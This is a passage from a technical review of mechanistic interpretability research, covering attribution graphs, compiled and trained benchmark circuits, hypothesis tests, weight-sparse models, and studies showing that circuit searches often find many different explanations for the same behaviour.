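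They then trained four-layer models with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. These models developed slots and readers but no gate, whether their training prompts always repeated labels or only sometimes did. Gao and Gao realized that the training data did not require a gate, because copying the matching label was always right. In a third version of the data, they made the correct label unpredictable whenever no label repeated.

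| Training data | Margin without repeats | Margin with repeats | Accuracy of the gate direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of prompt, copying always right | 8.8 | 8.8 | 60% |
| Only prompts with repeats | 10.3 | 10.4 | 54% |
| Both kinds, copying never right without repeats | 1.8–2.3 | 8.7–9.1 | 81–100% |

The first two rows each show one run, and the third gives the range over the four runs that learned the task. Accuracy is how often the direction correctly separates the two kinds of prompt, and chance is 50%.

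All four models in the third row developed a gate. Some sign of it in the activations was almost guaranteed, because a model's activations must differ between the two kinds of prompt if its answers do. Steering provides better evidence. Pushing the activations along the gate direction made one model respond to prompts with repeats as if they had none, made another respond to prompts without repeats as if they had some, and produced both effects in a third. It had little effect in the fourth.

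This supports the claim that a gate forms if copying is a mistake when nothing repeats. It is still a hypothesis that training on ordinary text produced the gates in the pretrained models for the same reason. Testing it would require changing how often unrepeated labels are informative in a model's pretraining data.

### Attribution graphs

Gao and Gao started from a particular task and worked with attention heads. Researchers can also use attribution graphs to propose a circuit for any single prompt, using units smaller than heads. Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in two 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

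The method begins by replacing parts of the model with ones that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a network trained to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's, but only a few are active at a time, so each is more likely to have a recognizable meaning. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later MLPs.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build the replacement for one prompt. Researchers substitute transcoders for the MLPs and add an error term equal to whatever the transcoders get wrong. The replacement then matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt. Next, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization at the values they had on the prompt. The features now affect one another only through fixed linear maps, so their contributions add up. *Circuit Tracing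 in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ combines the direction that the source writes, the frozen path through the model and the direction that the target reads. If the source has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the target's input. The researchers then discard weak connections, and people usually group similar features by hand and name the groups.

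This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers still have to test it on the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, explains that an ablation inside the replacement would agree with the graph by definition. It therefore ablates features in the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions. The results can differ because an ablation can change the original's attention patterns, which are fixed in the replacement.

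In the best-known case, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. In a test resembling an interchange intervention, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would probably not give that answer.

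But the same researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are therefore a selection of successes, and even these graphs leave out much of the computation. For instance, they treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why a head attended where it did.

A graph can also divide the computation differently from the model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a cross-layer transcoder on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found individual neurons that raise the logits of years later than the one in the prompt and lower those of earlier years. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the graph contained sensible features that raised the logits of later years. But the most influential feature favoured large numbers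 whatever the starting year, so it would raise the logit of 62 even if the starting year ended in 90. Another responded only to starting years ending in a number between 06 and 14.

Goodfire considers the results a successful replication, with some intriguing differences from the known mechanism. These differences may arise because the transcoder spreads one general comparison over many narrow features. If so, the features can predict the right answer without being the units GPT-2 uses.

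A model does not necessarily use a feature that people can recognize. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features by strength, and the strongest require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. For the weaker claims, it cites a control in which sparse autoencoders, a related kind of network that reconstructs activations, score almost as well on several common tests when their directions stay close to their random starting values.

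Some researchers now state in advance what a graph has to show. The study of latent planning asked whether models choose a rhyming word before they reach the end of a line. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) summarizes the study's two conditions for planning. The model must represent the planned word before producing it, and this representation must causally affect which word it produces.

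### Circuits made of neurons

If the model's own neurons are interpretable enough, researchers don't need transcoders, which might compute the answer differently from the model. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. For the question about state capitals, they found small sets of neurons that carry out individual steps, such as finding a city's state, and steering these sets changed the answer. The two-step account therefore doesn't depend on features that a transcoder introduced.

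*ADAG* (2026) automates working out what each group of neurons does. It groups the neurons and generates a description of each group from what activates it and what it affects. The paper applies this method to questions about capitals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, and also includes steering experiments.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable without any decomposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, but calls this a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The estimate and the Goodfire result both make neuron circuits more promising,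 but knowing what individual neurons mean doesn't explain how they work together.

### A change of priorities

Two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team followed a year later. It used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

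Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The change also reflects more urgent needs. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved.

Translating activations into ordinary language has proved easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one method for doing this. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

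## Checking the methods on models whose circuit is known

Goodfire compared an attribution graph with the greater-than mechanism in GPT-2 small, but that reference mechanism was itself inferred from earlier patching experiments. If the two had disagreed badly, either could have been wrong. Almost every circuit in a pretrained model has this problem. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, argue that a procedure for confirming circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones in practice, and we can't check this on a model whose true circuit is unknown.

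Researchers get test cases by compiling a program directly into a transformer's weights, training a more ordinary network to follow a circuit chosen in advance, or using natural models. The first two provide a known circuit to compare a method's answer with. The right answer for a natural model is unknown, so researchers score methods by a substitute, usually faithfulness.

### Programs compiled into weights

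Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. This program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages their marks. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

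Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It draws the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates the operations one at a time. An operation on single positions becomes an MLP. A "select" becomes the QK circuit of an attention head, and the "aggregate" that uses it becomes the OV circuit. Tracr then assigns these blocks to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. For the program above, the first MLP computes the marks and a head in the second layer averages them. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing, so a search method that includes either in the circuit has made a mistake.

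Compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, no two variables share a dimension, and they have no layer normalization. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. To make the models more realistic, they compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned projection. The model for the program above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But a compressed sorting model reached nearly perfect accuracy while its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, where the compiled program used a separate dimension for each possible position. Compression had changed the algorithm, so the source code no longer reliably described what the model computed.

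*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the type of transcoder used to build many attribution graphs on a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs, because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers and bypass the steps in between. A model may therefore have intermediate steps that its attribution graph doesn't show.

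### Training a network to follow a given circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit came from a program compiled with Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification.

The training method builds on interchange interventions. The researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they make the same swaps in the network and the program, and penalize any difference between the two outputs. This alone is not enough, because components outside the circuit can still affect the answer. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the network adds up three components:

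$$A = 3x+2, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x.$$

Only $A$ should affect the output. In an example with invented numbers, the output is 5 when $x$ is 1. Swapping in the value of $A$ for $x=4$ gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts. But swapping in the value of $B$ for $x=4$ instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should still be 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness penalty, which applies whenever a swap outside the circuit moves the output away from the right answer.

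In networks trained without this penalty, components outside the circuit often had large effects. Networks trained with it passed every swap on the validation data, inside and outside the circuit. Their weights were also distributed much more like normally trained weights than compiled weights are. The known circuit is still an imperfect reference, because zero-ablating components outside it could change the output, although mean-ablating them did not. One likely reason is that the penalty allows outside components to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes.

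Gupta and colleagues then ran five search methods on 16 of the models and measured how well each ranked the true edges above the false ones.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ACDC | significantly better than every method except EAP-IG |
| EAP-IG | no significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on edges (learns which edges to keep) | no significant difference from EAP-IG |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
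| EAP | poor |

Earlier comparisons, which used circuits found by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better, and Syed and colleagues' results had mostly favoured EAP over ACDC. Known circuits make the comparison cleaner, but they don't settle which method works best on naturally trained models. EAP depends on a single gradient, and the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks until they passed every swap. EAP's poor result may therefore come partly from this training. ACDC may also have had an advantage, since it tests edges by intervening, much as the training did.

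Each InterpBench model is tiny and has only one circuit, whereas a language model runs many at once, so a method that finds the right circuit in an InterpBench model may still fail on a large model. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these small models won't find it in a large one either.

### Benchmarks on natural models

The benchmark MIB tests methods on models that learned their tasks through ordinary training. In its circuit track, researchers submit either several circuits of different sizes or a score for each component, which the benchmark uses to build the circuits. MIB measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a method does well if its small circuits are faithful. Mueller and colleagues provide a public test set for development and keep a private one for the online leaderboard,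 which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. In the circuit track, strategies that combined several methods did particularly well, as did those that filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. The leaderboard accepts new submissions, so this ranking holds only for the 2025 competition.

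A high score means that a method finds small circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour under one kind of ablation, not that the model uses those circuits. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments commonly differ and notes that the ablation partly defines the task. For indirect object identification, zero ablation tests what makes the model output the right name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences assumes that the answer is a name and tests only how the model chooses which one. A different circuit can be best for each test, so a leaderboard that uses one type of ablation can't establish which is "the" circuit.

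### Hypothesis tests on six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested whether six published circuits have the properties that researchers expect of a circuit. Two were hard-coded with Tracr, one for reversing a sequence and one for calculating the proportion of "x" tokens. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers, for induction, indirect object identification, the greater-than task and completing Python documentation (docstrings).

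Each of the three strict tests has a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit. A circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Hard-coded (both) | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the better score | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
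| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score is unrelated to the full model's | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | Removing an edge from the circuit changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge, over 90% of the time | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The hard-coded circuits passed all three tests, which is good evidence that the tests don't reject true circuits, at least simple ones. None of the discovered circuits passed all three. The induction and docstring circuits, which did best, also came from small models.

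However, the equivalence test is demanding in an odd way because it counts only which of the two does better. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1.$$

A circuit would fail the equivalence test if its logit difference were 0.01 too low on every prompt, but would pass if it were 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest. A circuit can also pass because the test used too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

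The minimality test requires knowing how much the score changes when an unnecessary edge is removed. To estimate this, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, assumed these paths were unnecessary, and removed edges from them. Two circuits failed the test, so the researchers deleted edges from them in order, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect object identification circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

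The circuit for indirect object identification had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, which is compatible with the edge test finding removable edges. Wang and colleagues tested heads instead of edges and allowed other heads to be removed first, so a backup head could count as necessary. In the edge test, a real backup path can look unnecessary as long as the main path works. The removable edges may therefore be a mixture of edges included by mistake and real backups, and the edge test can't distinguish them.

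Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits, which fall short of the ideal, with random ones. This is an easier test, but it checks whether the circuits are arbitrary. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. In all four cases, removing the discovered circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

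Removal alone can be a misleading test of a circuit. On the indirect object identification and greater-than tasks, removing the discovered circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, which add information of their own. This did not happen when the replacement values were zero.

### Models with very few connections

If circuits in ordinary models are too tangled to check, we can train models with simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

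They defined circuits with single neurons and channels as nodes and single nonzero weights as edges. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the task loss at a target level, and mean-ablated the rest. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

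One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quote mark. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so the last token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

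The strongest evidence comes from a bracket-counting circuit, because it predicted mistakes in the full, unpruned model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A later head checks whether this average is high enough to mean a nested list. Averaging should make the model prone to mistakes, because the same number of open brackets gives a lower average over more tokens. In an invented example, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list made it add one too many. Making the list longer also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

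The researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Replacing the excluded nodes with values from random text, as causal scrubbing requires, was much harder than replacing them with their averages. The approach also relies on sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

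Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense version of one task. The real task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and the same sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes.

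The model had never learned this rule, so the search must have created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to delete. Even with only 1,000 nodes, a search can choose from about $10^{57}$ possible sets of 30. Some of the deleted nodes normally cancel the effects of other nodes, so deleting the right ones can leave almost any output.

Drori found the same problem in circuits for sensible tasks. One head attended from the last token to the name in the full model, but attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked only because the remaining value channels responded almost exclusively to names. Some nodes also changed function. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

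Drori also tested how circuits behave on new prompts. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", the model should continue with "her", matching the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could get every answer right by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences.

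Normalization makes this kind of error more likely. A pruned model has a smaller residual stream, so the final normalization scales it up more. A few nodes that contribute little in the full model can then determine the answer. Keeping the scaling at its full-model value made the circuits much larger, and it improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

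These results don't apply equally to the original study. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have made the pronoun circuit about 100 nodes larger. OpenAI's researchers used mean ablation throughout and also checked that removing a circuit from the full model destroyed the model's performance on the task. The nonsense circuit could not pass that check, because the full model can't do the nonsense task. But a circuit whose nodes have changed function could pass it, because those nodes may matter to the full model for other reasons. Drori presents the objections as evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse models.

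Commenters mostly accepted the findings. One called the changes in the nodes' behaviour a crisp demonstration, but was surprised about zero ablation because they had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Another had seen similar effects elsewhere and proposed having an adversary choose which excluded nodes to ablate, so as to make the loss as high as possible, instead of always ablating all of them. A circuit that depends on a convenient cancellation would then fail. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. The idea resembles the pessimal ablation in compact proofs.

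### Looking for a circuit where none should exist

Any search method could use a control like Drori's nonsense task, by running the same search on a task where it should find nothing. A 10-node circuit is some evidence of a real mechanism if the nonsense version of the task needs 30 nodes, but very little if the nonsense version also needs 10.

Drori's nonsense task still divided the names by gender, which the model does represent, so the search could build the false circuit from real gender detectors and had to create only their connection to the output. Dividing the ten names at random would be a harder control, because the search would have to create more of the mechanism. The gap between the real circuit and the false one should then widen if the real one reflects something the model learned.

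An untrained model is another useful control. Drori cites earlier work in which networks with random weights performed well on vision tasks after masking alone, much as flexible alignment maps can find an algorithm in a random network. Scoring a circuit by how closely it matches the full model, instead of by how well it does the task, also helps. On the nonsense task, the circuit would score well on task performance but poorly on matching the model, because the model fails at the task.

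*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for a separate explanation of each weight in OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, but this was not true of the dense models. If the procedure could find an explanation for whatever weight it was given, it should have done equally well on the dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, even if pruning doesn't reliably show how they work together.

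## Whether repeated analyses find the same circuit

Drori pruned one model 100 times for the same pronoun task, and many of the resulting circuits failed on sentences that the full model handled well. Most circuit studies run a search once and call the result "the" circuit for a behaviour, which is justified only if the tests rule out every other candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data permit only one set of parameter values.

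### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They chose a network this small so they could list every possible circuit. They then tested two strategies for explaining the network.

In the where-then-what strategy, which ACDC and its successors follow, researchers look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its neurons. In the what-then-where strategy, which is used in causal abstraction, they start from a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm requires.

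For where-then-what, the researchers ran every subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent sets of labels. For example, suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as true and AND if we count only values above 1.5, so both labels fit its activations.

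For what-then-where, they tried only two algorithms. They found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

These counts overstate the number of real alternatives, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. XOR also has only four input combinations, so its tests are easy to pass. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

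### Two accurate circuits with few shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits, penalizing the reuse of edges from a circuit already found. For indirect object identification, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

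Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in the normal model, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit is therefore not an independent backup, perhaps because it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or because the rest of the damaged model overwhelms its output.

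The circuits also had more in common than their low overlap suggests. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits from a series of repeated searches, though none would be expected to by chance. A circuit with only those 11 edges got more than 90% of the prompts right. The researchers then cut it to a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate and ran from the input through the first MLP to the values of one late attention head and on to the output.

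This head is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the right name in the full model. In the three-edge circuit it receives no queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once, which leaves the right name ahead. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by using the head in a way that the full model doesn't.

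*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that a model's output is a sum of thousands of small contributions, so many different subsets add up to nearly the same total. Any subset that still scores the right answer above the alternatives will pass the test for a circuit. This argument explains why searches find so many circuits, but it would also apply to behaviours the model lacks, such as performing Drori's nonsense task.

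The circuits differ partly because some searches require them to reproduce too little of the model's behavior. With a search method called Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits for this task overlapped by 6% when the search rewarded only the right name. That overlap rose to 34% when the search had to match the model's whole output distribution.

### Phantom specialization

Two different circuits may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by changing only how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts per condition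 in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in four of the five models. We might conclude from the structure alone that these models have special machinery for rare words.

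To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. Edges that ACDC found only for rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. The researchers call this phantom specialization, meaning a difference in structure with no matching difference in function.

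Repeated searches within one band varied in the same way. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own.

They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt the stream came from at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the layers where the swap worked best were mostly close to the output, where the stream may contain little more than the answer.

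The study's positive control is more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, ablating groups of components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on one rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

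### Would two analysts report the same thing?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether circuits could serve as evidence for such documentation, given that two competent analysts might choose different settings. Mahale varied the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the rule for choosing circuit size, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts, and took every option from published code.

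This gave 15,840 combinations for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved. The flip rate $F$ is the chance that two different settings, drawn at random, disagree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_s \frac{k_s}{N}\cdot\frac{k_s-1}{N-1}.$$

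Here $k_s$ is the number of settings, out of $N$, that lead to statement $s$. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, reached in 41% of settings, was that many components take part, mainly in early layers. The second most common, reached in 28%, was that a few components take part, mainly in late layers.

Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches find some information about where the behaviour is located, but not reliably enough for two analysts to agree.

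Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same prompts. Both circuits in a pair succeeded or both failed 60% of the time, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence against phantom specialization, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail together.

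### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | Pythia, copying a word | GPT-2 small, indirect object identification |
| What varied | word frequency and prompt sample | seven choices in the analysis |
| Search | ACDC | attribution methods |
| Circuit accuracy | at least 80% of the model's, above 70 million parameters | about 51% to 95%, rising with size |
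| Test of function | accuracy on other conditions | agreement on single prompts, corrected for chance |

A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits had about 51% accuracy on a task with two possible answers. Two circuits that answer at random won't agree more often than chance, so their low kappa isn't evidence about whether accurate circuits share a mechanism.

Kappa can also be low for accurate circuits. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the prompts, but kappa is 0. They might still run the same algorithm and fail on different borderline cases.

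The circuits in the Pythia study might have scored no better on this measure. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Average accuracy in these models was 88% to 96%, so pairs would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The choice of measure could therefore explain most of the apparent conflict over function.

The search method probably contributes too. Mahale relied on the family of methods that includes EAP-IG. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, its circuits were only 2% to 24% accurate, although they became more accurate with more edges.

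The task seems a less likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues found circuits for indirect object identification that differed greatly in structure yet all got nearly every prompt right. Someone could settle the question by keeping only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid and testing whether edges found under one setting help under another.

What counts as an explanation also differs between the two studies. Mahale's statements concern layers and size, and two circuits can run the same algorithm in different layers. The high flip rate is therefore not evidence of several algorithms, though it is a serious problem for an auditor who has to file such a statement.

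### Subsets of one group of neurons

Researchers often show that a group of components matters by changing all of them at once. For example, Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is needed. Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models because each group has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

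The questions needed two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz patched in the neurons' activations from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the first-step answer ("Simba" in this example) for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

Flipping the answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

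These alternatives may reflect the model's confidence more than duplicate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the model's lead for the right answer is 2.5, any three neurons can flip the answer, so there can be up to four such sets with no neurons in common. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. In Yavuz's data, subsets with no neurons in common existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, but the pattern fits this arithmetic, which roughly applies because the neurons' effects were close to additive.

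### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores partly reflect how researchers ablate the model outside the circuit. The same choice affects which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited heads within a layer. When they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every circuit. In Mahale's grid, the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size.

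Yavuz gives an example in which two ablations lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The reduction also appeared on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions had no effect, because those values hardly changed between questions. The model relied on the neurons' nearly constant values, which a matched control with random neurons would not have revealed. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular country.

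Results can be ambiguous even when several ablations seem to agree. In the Pythia study, edges specific to one band helped slightly more on their own band than on the others under resample ablation. This difference was not significant under zero or mean ablation, and the researchers attribute it to the resampling. But zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little difference to measure. Under mean ablation, the difference in these models was larger than under resample ablation (7 percentage points instead of 3 at 1 billion parameters) but less certain. A weak specialization for word frequency therefore remains possible.

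### Self-repair and standing counterweights

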